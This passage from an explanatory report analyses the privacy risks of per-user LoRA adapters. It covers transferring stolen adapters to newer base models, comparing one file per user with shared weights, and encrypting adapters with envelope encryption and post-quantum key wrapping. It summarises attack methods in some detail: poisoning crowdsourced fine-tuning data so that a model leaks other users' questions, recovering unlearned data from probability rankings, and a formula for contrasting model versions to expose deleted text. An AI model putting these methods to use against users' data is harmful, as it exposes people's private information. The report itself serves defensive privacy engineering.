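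The versions that use no stored history are the closest to a thief's position. In one, the new base model generates 512 film descriptions from the tag names. In another, the descriptions come from public data. The table shows how often the model predicted the tag the person had chosen, averaged over 19 people.

| Upgrade | Old personal model | New base, general adapter | Moved with made-up films | Moved with public films | Retrained on the person's own tags |
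|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3% | 38.9% | 53.1% | 53.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 58.0% | 61.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0% | 43.3% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 57.2% |

With made-up films, the moved adapters kept 82% to 92% of the advantage that personal training had given the old model. On the refreshed Qwen3-4B, Heirloom with made-up films scored 55.7%, compared with 51.6% for a plain copy of the adapter.

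A control experiment confirms that personal preferences were transferred as well as skill at tagging. When the teacher was the old base model with the general adapter, using the person's own film descriptions, accuracy was around 43% to 44% on all three upgrades.

The moved adapter gave wrong answers to about 15% of the questions that the old personal model had answered correctly. An owner might notice this, but a thief would hardly care. Leaving out the filter made little difference here, since adding one like Trans-LoRA's, trained on the person's own films, changed average accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

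For product reviews, the model had to predict how many stars a person gave. On the larger Qwen upgrade, 20 people's old adapters were right 74.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the new base model with a general adapter. Moved adapters reached 74.0% when the move used public reviews, but only 70.0% when it used reviews generated by the new model. A thief would therefore benefit from collecting real examples of the kind of text the victim's adapter handles, which are easy to find for reviews.

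The evidence on style is thinner. Chen and colleagues moved headline-writing adapters for ten people who each had at least 510 articles, and scored the resulting headlines by word overlap with the person's own. When the move used public articles, the adapters kept about 94% of the gain from personalization on the larger Qwen upgrade and 66% on the smaller one. But the full gain was less than two points on a 100-point scale, and word overlap is a poor measure of how someone writes. A better test would use moved adapters to repeat *IMPersona*, in which people chatted with imitations of someone they knew. Nobody appears to have done this.

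A film-tag adapter contains few facts, so these results don't settle whether personal facts would carry over from an adapter trained on someone's conversations. There is reason to expect that some would be lost, because the new adapter learns only from the old model's answers. If no prompt touches on the owner's illness, for example, the answers may never mention it. A thief who guesses the right questions can get the illness into the training answers, but can then read about it there without moving the adapter.

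Moving an adapter is therefore mostly useful to someone who wants to keep using it, for instance to write in the victim's style with a more capable model. A thief who only wants information from the adapter can run it on the old base model.

### What an upgrade does to a stolen file

Base models change often. According to Chen and colleagues, Apple's on-device model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. Owners have good reason to want their adapters to keep working after such changes, and researchers are making that easier. Some of the methods that Chen and colleagues list transfer an adapter's behaviour to the new model, as Heirloom does, while others change the original training so that the adapter will suit later versions.

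The same tools work for a thief, because they don't depend on who owns the file. Heirloom's most privacy-friendly setting is also the most useful one for theft, because it lets the owner discard every film description and tag and so also works for someone who never had them. The thief still needs the adapter, both base models and some computing time. On a phone, moving an adapter between the 4-billion-weight Qwen models using made-up films took about two hours and 20 minutes, and a thief can use a faster machine.

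A stolen adapter still works after its base model is retired, as long as copies of the old weights exist. A thief can also use those copies to move the adapter to a newer model. If the old model was built into a phone's operating system, it remains on every phone whose owner hasn't installed the update that replaces it, although extracting it may be hard.

Retiring the old base model works better when the model is closed and runs on the provider's servers, because projection compares the old weights with the new ones and the teacher can't run without the old weights. But a thief with a stolen login session may already have copied the personalised model's behaviour from its replies. Using only the replies, without the probabilities, lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 3.3 points in the film test, where the prompts were the person's own film descriptions.

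Once the adapter has moved, the thief no longer needs the old base model, and the new adapter can serve as the teacher for the next move. Wang and colleagues moved reasoning adapters from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B and then to Gemma-7B, and the score rose from 43.3% to 43.4% and then 45.0%. Projection worked less well in a similar chain of image models, where one of three styles drifted noticeably further from the target. No one has yet tracked a personal adapter through several successive moves.

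A legitimate upgrade also creates new things to steal. For a while the user directory may hold both the old and new adapters, and it also holds the old model's recorded answers, which take up only about 3.8 KB for 128 films. Reading these answers requires no base model, and if the prompts were the person's own films, the answers largely match the tags the person originally chose. Heirloom deletes them when the move is complete, but a backup made during the upgrade could still contain them.

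## Is one file per user riskier than user data in shared weights?

One file per user is riskier if the attacker can copy the provider's files, because each file holds traces of one person's data and is usually stored under that person's account name. It is safer if the attacker can only use the product or download its published weights, because other users' data never enter the shared weights.

### How the two designs hold personal data

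In shared training, the provider pools many users' conversations and uses them to update one set of weights, either the base model's own or those of a single adapter that everyone uses. Each training step computes a correction from a small batch of examples and adds it to the weights. Each correction depends on the current weights, so one user's message slightly changes every later step. The provider therefore can't remove that user's influence just by subtracting the corrections computed from their messages, even if it saved every one, because other users' corrections would also have been different without those messages.

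With one file per user, Anna's corrections go only into her own adapter. The provider loads that adapter for her requests and no one else's.

Some systems put user data in both shared weights and personal files. *PLUME* (2026) describes OPPU's general recipe as training a global adapter on all users' pooled histories, then a personal adapter for each user. In OPPU's experiments, the pooled data came from people outside the test group. A provider that pooled everyone's data would leave traces of Anna's data in the global adapter even after deleting her personal one.

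A provider can also make the personal part much smaller. LINEUP, the system in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), replaces each personal adapter with a code of eight numbers that is used with shared components. Eight numbers are too few to store the text of a conversation, so a thief would learn little from the code alone. But the provider still has to protect the shared components and the users' histories.

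### What attackers can get from shared weights

An attacker who has some of a person's writing can test whether that person contributed to a shared update, even if none of those texts were in the training data. Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026), in *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*, fine-tuned a small model with 125 million weights on documents from some sources (people and organisations) but not others. They took up to 16 new documents from each source and measured how much the update raised the probability of each token. They compared these scores with those from sources known not to have contributed, limited how much any one document could count, and averaged the results.

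The AUC was 0.83 for mailboxes from the energy company Enron, whose staff emails became public, and 0.65 for Reddit accounts. With a threshold meant to wrongly flag 5% of non-contributors, the method found 11% of the contributing mailboxes and 9% of the contributing Reddit accounts. So the attack works poorly on individuals, at least with a model this small, and a correct result reveals only that the person contributed. With one file per user, a thief doesn't need this test, because an adapter in Anna's folder already shows that the provider trained on her data.

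Other customers can sometimes extract training text from a shared model. Furukawa and Oprea (*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, 2026) fine-tuned models on 5,040 maths and coding questions that stood in for users' contributions. An attacker who could only read the model's answers asked for questions on about 400 topics, such as matrices, and collected roughly 40,000 answers. These answers reproduced 2.38% of the training questions almost word for word when the model was Qwen2.5-14B.

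The attacker recovered much more after contributing to the training data. Besides ordinary questions and answers, they submitted examples in which someone asks for a question on a topic and the model replies with one of the attacker's own questions. This taught the model to answer such requests with training questions, including other people's. With 50 of these poisoned examples, the share recovered rose to 8.84%. For Llama-3.1-8B on another data set, it rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. Filters for suspicious training data missed most of the poisoned examples.

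A personal adapter doesn't face this attacker, because no other user contributes to its training. But even with shared weights, the attacker has to work out which of the 40,000 answers are real training questions, and can tell who wrote them only if the text identifies the writer. Private messages often would, though maths questions rarely do.

**Does mixing dilute the data?** *FlexOlmo* (2025) has the closest thing to a direct comparison. It describes a language model built from modules that different data owners train separately. The researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

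| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the maths data | 0.1% |
| Trained on the maths data alone | 1.6% |
| Maths module combined with the other owners' modules | 0.7% |

Combining the modules cut extraction by more than half, which supports the idea that a mixture protects each contributor. However, a collection of maths documents is a poor stand-in for one person's messages, and someone with the combined weights might be able to run the maths module separately and extract data at the higher rate.

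The training method can make a bigger difference than mixing users' data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an attack on GPT-2 that detected 82.6% of the training texts after full fine-tuning but 1.5% after LoRA training on the same data. A small adapter therefore doesn't necessarily leak more about individual texts than a large set of weights. Providers can use LoRA for shared training too, so this result doesn't favour either design.

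**Published weights** also let attackers train the model further. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught models the email addresses of people at Enron, then trained them on unrelated text until they gave fewer addresses correctly. The attack has the model guess addresses for a list of names, then trains a LoRA adapter on the guesses to which the model assigns the highest probability. The attacker doesn't need to know whether any guess is right.

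Across six models, this raised the share of correct addresses for 100 target people by 6 to 21 percentage points. In a control experiment, the same adapters raised the share from 42% to 63% on a model that had once seen the targets' addresses, but did not raise it on a matched model that had never seen them. The attack therefore recovers information the model had already learned. It worked much less well when the link between name and answer was random. All six models were small, with at most four billion weights.

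### Removing one person from shared weights

The reliable way to remove Anna's data from shared weights is to retrain them without it. For a large base model, this can be too expensive to do for each request. Schneider and colleagues mention SISA, a method that splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion request affects only one part. One file per user is the extreme case, with one part per person. If user data went only into a shared adapter, retraining is much cheaper, and a provider could do it every month for all the requests received since the last retraining.

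Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights to stop the model from giving the unwanted answers. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people with birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers, trained a model until it repeated every fact exactly, and then tried to remove some of the facts.

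One method lowers the probability of the correct answers and is designed to keep the model's other behaviour unchanged. Afterwards, the model produced nonsense when asked for the postcodes. But the training had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, so Hu and colleagues recovered about 97% of the characters in five people's postcodes by choosing the *least* probable letter or digit at each position. The same approach did no better than chance on a model retrained without those people's data.

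Another method, negative preference optimisation, hid the facts less completely, so Hu and colleagues chose the *most* probable letter or digit at each position instead. This recovered little more than asking directly did. Negative preference optimisation also sharply weakened the attack in *Sleeping Secrets*. A wider search still came closer to the right postcodes than random guessing did, so some traces remained.

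Hu and colleagues needed the model's probabilities, but an attacker can sometimes succeed with ordinary answers. *Leak@k* (2025) found that almost all existing unlearning methods appear to work when a tester checks only the model's most probable answer, but the removed information reliably returns when the tester samples many answers. The paper's own method avoided this on one of three benchmarks, so better unlearning may be possible.

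Full retraining also has a weakness if the attacker kept the old weights. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, combined the old and retrained models to find what the provider had removed. For each possible next token, the attack computes

log q = log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities from the old and retrained models, and w sets how strongly the attack favours tokens that became less probable after the removal. Suppose the old model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.3 and "diabetes" 0.2 after the words "She has", while the retrained model gives them 0.3 and 0.02. The old model alone would pick "asthma". With w = 2, q is proportional to p_old² / p_new, which is 0.3 for "asthma" and 2 for "diabetes", so the attack picks "diabetes", which the removed data had made more probable.

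Wu and colleagues gave the attack the first half of each removed passage. On one data set, it completed 10.1% of the passages exactly with only the pre-deletion version of a small model, and 22.4% with the versions from before and after the deletion. For Llama-2-7B, the figure rose from 38.4% to 43.8%. Anyone who downloaded published weights before the deletion has the old version. A thief with a personal adapter has a similar pair from the start, because the base model is the version without the user's data.

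### The Separable Expert Architecture

Schneider and colleagues proposed the Separable Expert Architecture in April 2026 to avoid unlearning altogether. This Microsoft design, described earlier, has two shared layers (a frozen base model and four subject adapters) and a 2 to 5 MB directory for each user. Its main rule is that everything specific to a user stays in that user's directory, so the provider can remove the user by deleting the directory, without retraining anything.

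Schneider and colleagues tested this on Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four synthetic users and 20 prompts, five for each subject.

| Measure | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the unpersonalised answer (1 = identical) | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Keywords of the user's preferred style, per answer | 1.71 | 0.63 |
| Cases that passed the return-to-baseline check | 82% | 89% |
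| Contamination between users | 0.009 | 0.049 |

The first two rows are meant to show that the directory changes the answers. The overlap is low, but two random answers from the same unpersonalised model would also differ, and Schneider and colleagues don't report by how much. The keyword count varied widely between users, averaging 3.01 for the security expert and 0.21 for the general user on Phi-3.5-mini.

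Contamination measures how much more similar two users' answers are than the shared model would explain. It should be near zero in this design because the system loads one user's directory at a time. Each of the four users also had a different subject, which Schneider and colleagues acknowledge is the easiest case. Two security experts who prefer different styles would be a harder test.

### Why deletion rests on the design

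The software runs the return-to-baseline check before the deletion. It answers general prompts without loading the user's directory, then compares the word frequencies in these answers with those in stored answers from the unpersonalised system. The difference must stay below about 0.30, twice the noise floor of about 0.15.

Both sets of answers come from the same shared weights, and neither uses the directory, so a failure rate of 18% doesn't mean that 18% of the user's influence remains. Schneider and colleagues attribute the failures to randomness in the answers, which is probably the main cause. But the average difference was about 0.21, and if the noise floor is the average difference between two unpersonalised samples, randomness alone should have produced a figure closer to 0.15. Something else may have differed between the runs, such as the software settings used to generate the stored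 answers.

Schneider and colleagues' results look more like one continuous spread than the two distinct groups they describe. They report passes below 0.30 and failures above it, and take this as a sign that no partial user influence remains. But the limit itself was about 0.30, so the passes had to fall below it and the failures above. As they loosened the limit from one to three times the noise floor, the pass rate for Phi-3.5-mini rose steadily, from 24% to 51%, 82%, 93% and 97%.

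The check can catch a fault that makes the software load the directory when it shouldn't, but it can't show that the directory is gone, because the result would be the same if the deletion then failed. The argument for deletion depends on the rule that user data never enter the shared weights. An auditor could test that rule directly by computing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the shared weight files before and after personal training. If the hashes match, the training didn't change those files.

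Synthetic users are enough to test this separation, because it doesn't depend on who the user is. They don't show how much a real person's directory would reveal or how well the personalisation would work for real people. Schneider and colleagues also didn't attack the system, for example by trying to make it load someone else's directory.

Personal data can also get into the shared layers in two ways. The base model's original training data may include a user's public posts, and deleting the directory doesn't affect those. Schneider and colleagues also suggest later updating the shared adapters from users' interactions, with differential privacy to limit what each person contributes. That could improve the adapters, but the shared weights would then no longer be free of user data.

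### What deleting the directory leaves behind

Schneider and colleagues say deletion is enough to remove a user's data "from the inference system", the part that answers questions. This is a narrower claim than saying that deletion removes the data from the company.

Deleting a user's adapter directory can leave copies of the data behind. The software merges the personal adapter with the shared ones before generating an answer, and the test system delayed cleaning up these merged adapters, so one could stay in memory after the directory is gone. The deletion procedure overwrites the files with zeros, but many solid-state drives write new data to a different physical location, so the old contents can survive for a time.

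Restoring an old backup brings back a deleted user's directory, so the provider has to keep a list of deleted users and delete their directories again after every restoration. In their survey of personal assistants, Lin and colleagues recommend testing a deletion both right after the request and after restoring old data.

The preference pairs or conversations used to train the adapter are easier to read than the adapter itself. The provider has a reason to keep them, because Schneider and colleagues' design requires new personal adapters whenever the base model changes.

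Server logs may contain the user's questions and answers, and the deletion procedure adds its own entry. Other software may have made summaries or search indexes from the same conversations. Lin and colleagues describe two benchmarks in which someone could reconstruct a deleted secret from the summaries and fragments that remained.

The provider can't delete a stolen copy of an adapter file from the thief's computer. Destroying the key to an encrypted directory can make its encrypted backups unreadable, but it doesn't affect a copy that someone has already decrypted.

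A provider that trains shared weights on user data has most of the same leftover data. It has no personal adapters to lose, but it must remove user data from the weights as well as the records.

### The designs side by side

The table assumes that the provider of separate files keeps user data out of the shared layers, as the Separable Expert Architecture does.

| Question | Many users' data in shared weights | One file per user |
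|---|---|---|
| How much effort does each victim take? | A lot: often thousands of queries or further training, with uncertain results | Little after the theft: load the file on the matching base model and question it |
| How many victims does one theft affect? | Everyone who contributed, usually to a small degree | One per file, or everyone if the thief copies the whole store |
| Can the thief tell whose data it is? | Only if the text or style gives it away | Usually, from the folder or account name |
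| How does the provider delete a person? | Retraining, or approximate unlearning that often leaves traces | Deleting the directory, its copies and the training records |
| What happens if the provider publishes the shared weights? | Anyone can attack them, and old copies remain after a deletion | The published weights contain no data from the personal training |
| What does one stolen key expose? | The key to the weights exposes the whole mixture | One user's data key exposes one person; a key that unlocks all the data keys exposes everyone |

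A provider can make attribution harder by naming folders with random codes and keeping the list that matches codes to users elsewhere. This helps against a thief who gets only the adapters, although someone who knows the owner may still recognise their style or subjects in an adapter's output.

Small files are also attractive targets. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) warns that adapters concentrate information in compact components that are easy to copy or tamper with. Tampering with shared weights affects everyone who uses them, but a personal adapter has only one user.

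### Which design is safer against which attacker

Other customers are a bigger threat when user data is in shared weights than when each user has a separate file. A customer can query shared weights trained on everyone's data, and may be able to poison the next round of training. With separate files, a customer can't reach another user's adapter unless the server loads it for the wrong person. Separate files are also safer against anyone who downloads the provider's published weights.

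Separate files are more useful than shared weights to a thief who wants one particular person's data. The thief can copy that person's adapter in three seconds, along with everything it learned about them, and query it without being noticed. To get the same data from shared weights, the thief would have to steal a much larger file and might recover nothing. Shared training can also use differential privacy to protect each person's whole contribution, but the same protection would make a personal adapter nearly useless.

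Separate files for each user add less risk if the provider keeps the original conversations, sorted by account, in the same storage, because a thief who gets in would take those first under either design. Separate files add the most risk when the provider has deleted the conversations, or when the adapter is on a server but the conversations never left the user's device.

**An insider or an intruder with access to all the storage** can copy everyone's adapters, with each person's data in a separate file. Shared weights are safer here too, unless separate keys prevent one person from opening all the files.

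For a user who later wants to leave, separate files are better as long as the provider can find all the copies. Neither design can undo a theft, but a thief learns far more about that user from a stolen adapter than from a stolen copy of the shared weights.

However, shared weights alone don't offer quite the same service as one file per user. They capture what users have in common, so a model that relies only on them can't open Anna's emails with "Hi" and Ben's with "Dear". The system also needs something that identifies or describes the user, such as a code or a written profile. A provider that adds written profiles to shared weights still has one file per user to protect, and a thief can read that file without any model.

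## What does encrypting the stored file protect?

Encryption protects a stored adapter from anyone who can copy the file but can't use its key, such as someone with a stolen disk, an old backup or access to a leaked storage folder. It does little against malware or an intruder who can use the key as the legitimate software does, and it doesn't protect a copy that someone has already decrypted.

Schneider and colleagues call encryption at rest a deployment requirement for their user directories, along with access controls and retention policies, but they don't give a design. The design below, usually called envelope encryption, is common for large collections of files.

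### How authenticated encryption works

AES is a symmetric cipher, which means that the same secret key encrypts and decrypts. It scrambles 16 bytes at a time, and AES-256 uses a 32-byte key. For longer files, Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) uses AES to turn a running counter into a stream of random-looking bits, then combines that stream with the file:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, N ‖ i+1)

Pᵢ is the i-th block of the file, Cᵢ is the same block encrypted, and K is the key. N is a 12-byte number called a nonce, and ‖ joins it to the counter. The operation ⊕ (XOR) flips the file's bits wherever the stream has a 1.

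This hides the content, but it doesn't stop anyone from changing it. Flipping a bit of Cᵢ flips the same bit of Pᵢ, and the layout of an adapter file is public, so an attacker can work out which bits hold the signs of the numbers in B. In the greeting example, an attacker without the key could flip two bits to change B from (2, −1) to (−2, 1). The scores would change from 5 and 3 to 1 and 5, and the assistant would open with "Dear".

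GCM therefore adds a 16-byte tag:

T = GHASH(H; D, C) ⊕ AES(K, N ‖ 1)

D is the authenticated data, which stays readable but can't be changed without detection. GHASH treats the blocks of D and the ciphertext C as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at H, a secret number derived from the key. When the software opens the file, it recomputes the authentication tag and rejects the file if the tags differ. Someone without the key has a negligible chance of finding the right tag for an altered file.

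The nonce must never repeat under the same key. If two versions of an adapter were encrypted with the same key and nonce, XORing the encrypted files would cancel out the keystream. A thief who already had the old version in plaintext could then read the new one, and could probably forge authentication tags as well.

### Saving and loading an adapter

Suppose a provider has just trained version 7 of the adapter for user 4821.

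1. The software generates a random 32-byte data key for this user and a random nonce.
2. It writes the authenticated data, which consists of the user number, the adapter version and a cryptographic hash of the base model's files. Each field has a fixed length. Otherwise user 482 with version 17 and user 4821 with version 7 would both come out as 48217.
3. It encrypts the adapter, its configuration file and the steering vectors as one package with AES-256-GCM.
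4. It sends the data key to a key-management service, a separate system that holds a wrapping key and never releases it. The service encrypts ("wraps") the data key and sends it back. On a phone or laptop, a security chip can do this job.
5. It puts the package in file storage and the wrapped key in a separate database, then erases the plaintext adapter and the data key from memory.

When the user next sends a request, the server reverses the process.

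1. It fetches the wrapped key and asks the key service to unwrap it. The service checks that this server has permission, and logs the request.
2. It assembles the authenticated data again. The user number comes from the login session, the version from the account database, and the hash from the base model that the server is actually running.
3. It checks the tag, and only uses the decrypted adapter if the tag matches.
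4. It loads the adapter and erases the data key. From then on the adapter is in memory in plaintext, where encryption at rest no longer helps.

The server must not take the authenticated data from the package it is checking. If it did, a swapped package with a truthful label would pass, because its label matches its contents.

When the values come from elsewhere, the tag check fails if someone puts Ben's package in Anna's folder, restores last year's version, or raises the adapter's strength in the configuration file. It also fails if the provider has changed the base model and forgotten to retrain the adapter. Detecting an old version depends on the version number in the account database, so an attacker who can edit that database can still restore one. The check doesn't test the adapter's quality, so if someone poisoned the training data, the software will encrypt the resulting adapter and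 later accept it as genuine. Anyone who obtains the data key can also make a valid package.

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a similar package for company-owned adapters. It contains the adapter's weights and configuration, encrypted with AES-256-GCM. The authenticated data are a version number for the file list, the adapter's identity and a hash of the plaintext. Their system checks the base model and tokenizer separately against a list of approved hashes.

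Checking a file's authentication tag doesn't help if an attacker replaces the file before it is loaded. Many programs allow this because they check the file and then pass its *path* to the library that loads models, which opens the file again. Li and colleagues tested this attack with base-model files and prevented it by passing the library the same bytes in memory that the software had just checked. A read-only disk image also works. They build the decrypted adapter in memory as well, which avoids leaving a plaintext copy in a temporary folder.

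### Ten million users

Ten million adapters of 3.4 MB take up 34 TB. Their data keys, at 32 bytes each, take up 320 MB, less than a hundred-thousandth of that. The nonce and tag add only 28 bytes to each package.

Encrypting the adapter files leaves the provider with much less data to keep secret, but the data keys are also much quicker to steal than the files. At 1 MB per second, copying 34 TB of files takes over a year, while copying 320 MB of keys takes a little over five minutes. The data keys therefore need wrapping too. If the wrapping key can't leave the key service, a thief with the whole key database still has to ask the service to unwrap each key.

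Decryption takes very little time. If one processor core decrypts 1 GB per second, a cautious figure for a processor with built-in AES instructions, it can decrypt one adapter in 3.4 milliseconds and all ten million in about nine and a half hours. The request to the key service may well take longer than the decryption, so a busy provider will want to keep recently used adapters in memory.

### Which attackers it stops

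| Attacker | What they can reach | Can they read the adapter? |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk | Encrypted packages, perhaps wrapped keys | No, if the wrapping key is in a separate service or a chip |
| Outsider who finds a leaked storage bucket (a shared cloud folder) | Encrypted packages | No, if the provider encrypted them before uploading |
| Rogue storage administrator | Packages and backups | Not without access to the key service |
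| Malware running as the logged-in user | Whatever the user's own programs can open | Usually yes |
| Intruder on the serving machine | Adapters in memory, and the server's right to unwrap keys | Yes, for every user whose key the server can use |

Cloud storage services commonly encrypt everything with keys they manage themselves, and decrypt it automatically for anyone with permission to read the bucket. This protects the files if someone steals a disk. But if the bucket is public by mistake, or its access key leaks, the service sends the intruder decrypted files. A provider can truthfully describe such files as "encrypted at rest", so a customer should ask who can use the key.

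An administrator who manages only the storage sees encrypted packages, but one who can also edit the key service's permissions can grant themselves access to the keys. If different people do these two jobs, an insider needs an accomplice. This separation doesn't stop an administrator who controls the serving software.

On a laptop, the protection depends largely on how the malware works. The infostealer that took the OpenClaw files got the device's private key because the key was in an ordinary file in the same folder. If the key had been in a security chip, the malware would have copied only encrypted data. But programs running under the owner's account can usually still use a key that they can't copy out of the chip, so more careful malware can use the chip to unwrap the data key. The operating system can make this harder by reserving the key for one signed application or by requiring a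 fingerprint each time, but neither measure helps if the malware controls the application.

A compromised server has the same advantage on a larger scale. The key service can't distinguish a request made for a user from one made for a thief, but it can limit how many it grants. If it limits unwrapping to 5,000 keys an hour, a thief needs 83 days to get all ten million, and the log shows whose keys were taken. The limit has to be high enough for the busiest hour of normal use, so a patient thief can still take many keys.

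The encrypted files also leak some information. GCM doesn't change a file's length, so if one package is 6.8 MB and another is 3.4 MB, the larger one probably has a higher rank or more adapted matrices. Padding every package to a standard size hides this and takes little extra storage. Timestamps still show when the provider last retrained each adapter.

Encrypting a package does not protect it from ransomware, which can encrypt the file again without decrypting it first, so the provider still needs backups.

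### Changing the keys

Key rotation can mean replacing only the wrapping key, which requires unwrapping each data key and wrapping it again with the new key. At 1,000 keys a second, this takes under three hours for ten million users and leaves the 34 TB of packages unchanged.

Replacing the *data* keys means decrypting and re-encrypting every package. At the same assumed 1 GB per second, this would take one core about 19 hours, and reading and writing the storage would probably take longer. It is the only useful response when a data key has leaked, because wrapping a leaked key again doesn't make it secret. It protects only the new package, since the thief can still open any old package that used the leaked key.

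The provider writes a new file every time it retrains a personal adapter, so it can generate a new data key each time with almost no extra work. A leaked key then exposes only one version of the adapter, and there is no risk of repeating a nonce under the same key.

If the provider destroys last year's wrapping key without first rewrapping the data keys that depend on it, nobody can read last year's backups. This is disastrous if it happens by accident, but a provider can also do it deliberately to delete data, a method called deletion by key destruction.

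### Recovering from a lost device

If the only key is in a phone's security chip, losing the phone means losing the adapter. An encrypted backup in the cloud doesn't help, because no other device can unwrap the data key needed to decrypt it.

Recovery usually works by encrypting the same data key a second time, under a key that is held by the provider or another of the owner's devices, or derived from a recovery code. Each of these gives an attacker another way to decrypt the adapter. If the provider can restore access for a customer who forgets their password, it can also open the adapter for an employee or for a thief who persuades the support desk. A recovery code keeps the provider out, but it has to be long and random, because a thief with the backup can try codes on their own computer without any limit on attempts. At 1,000 tries a second, guessing a six-digit PIN takes at most 17 minutes.

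An adapter's owner has a fourth choice, which is to keep no means of recovery and train a new adapter if the key is lost. Training took minutes for OPPU. Retraining may be better than keeping a spare key if the owner's chats or documents still exist, but it doesn't work for a system like Heirloom, whose selling point is that the owner can delete the history.

### Deleting by destroying the key

If the provider destroys every copy of a user's data key, every encrypted copy of the adapter becomes unreadable, including those in backups that the provider can't easily edit or has forgotten about, whereas overwriting a file affects only that one copy.

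Destroying a file's data key makes the backup copies unreadable only if the backups don't also contain that key. Many designs store the wrapped data key in the same package as the file because that is convenient. An old backup then holds both, and the key service can still unwrap the data key for as long as the wrapping key exists. Destroying the wrapping key would make that user's backups unreadable, but it would also make the files of the other 9,999,999 users unreadable.

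One solution is to keep the wrapped keys in the separate database from step 5 above. At around 60 bytes per wrapped key, ten million users need about 600 MB, so the provider can back up the database often and keep each backup only briefly. If it keeps backups for at most 30 days, a deletion takes full effect 30 days after the request, even if the packages stay in an archive for years. Alternatively, the key service can hold a separate wrapping key for each user and destroy it on request. This is cleaner, but the service then has to manage ten million keys.

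After the deletion, an auditor can restore an old backup of the packages and the oldest surviving backup of the key database, then try to open the deleted user's file. The attempt should fail. This test is more convincing than the return-to-baseline check.

Destroying the data key doesn't erase unencrypted records such as training conversations and server logs. If the provider encrypts those records with a separate data key for each user, it can destroy that key too. Neither step stops a thief who has already unwrapped the data key.

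### Wrapping keys against future attacks

A thief who can't decrypt a stolen adapter file today can keep it until a better method is available. Adapters are small, so storing a few million costs little, and what they reveal about someone's illness or way of writing may still be sensitive in twenty years.

The file encryption is the part of the protection least likely to fail. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)* describes symmetric ciphers as already secure against quantum computers. AI systems have begun to find new attacks on AES, a symmetric cipher, but so far only on weakened versions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher uses. The attack affects no system in use.

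A large quantum computer could break older public-key methods. If the key service wraps data keys with AES-256, the simplest kind of post-quantum key wrapping, the stored files don't depend on public-key cryptography. Public-key methods still matter for the connection that carries the unwrapped data key from the service to the server, since a thief could record that traffic. They also matter when a data key is wrapped for a recipient who doesn't already share a secret with the sender, for example when an owner's old phone wraps a data key for a new one.

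In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish the methods. They said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. The advice to move to those standards suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key methods rather than in AES, though the companies don't say so. Both now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

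The NIST standard for this job is ML-KEM. It can't wrap a chosen key directly, so the sender uses the recipient's public key to generate a 32-byte shared secret and a ciphertext from which that secret can be recovered only with the recipient's private key. The sender derives an AES key from the secret, wraps the data key with it, and stores the ciphertext next to the wrapped key. A draft on ML-KEM's security from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, recommends doing this within an existing framework, Hybrid Public Key Encryption, rather than designing a new scheme.

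On November 30, days before the joint statement, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems that ML-KEM relies on. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers reviewed the attack. They concluded that, at the sizes used in practice, it needs far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic still considers ML-KEM one of the strongest public-key algorithms available, but has less long-term confidence in the structured lattices it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the weaknesses in their joint statement are unrelated to this algorithm.

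The panel's advice, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, is to keep migrating, choose the highest security level that each application can support, and combine schemes built on different mathematics. For an adapter, this means ML-KEM-1024 together with an older method such as X25519, an elliptic-curve scheme:

wrapping key = KDF(s₁ ‖ s₂ ‖ context)

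Here s₁ is the secret from ML-KEM, s₂ is the one from X25519, and KDF is a function that turns them into an AES key. A thief has to recover both secrets, so if X25519 turns out to be weak, the wrap is still as strong as ML-KEM. This requires a sound way of combining the secrets. The forum thread *SP 800-227 is published* quotes NIST's guidance that a well-constructed combination should preserve the security of its parts.

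Storage is no reason to choose a lower ML-KEM security level. Project Eleven's *ML-KEM* gives the ciphertext size as 1,088 bytes for ML-KEM-768 and 1,568 bytes for ML-KEM-1024. At one ciphertext per user, ML-KEM-1024 ciphertexts for ten million users would take up 15.7 GB, about 0.05% of the adapters' 34 TB.

Replacing the keys inside devices is harder. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the US National Security Agency warned, in guidance dated December 2, that hardware roots of trust, the chips on which a device's other security depends, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The guidance is for military and intelligence systems, but a phone whose chip supports only older public-key methods has the same problem. Its owner could protect new wraps in software, which is less secure against malware, or wait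 for a new phone.

If a thief already has a package and its data key, wrapped only with an older method, rewrapping the key in the provider's copy adds no protection to the stolen copy.

### After a theft

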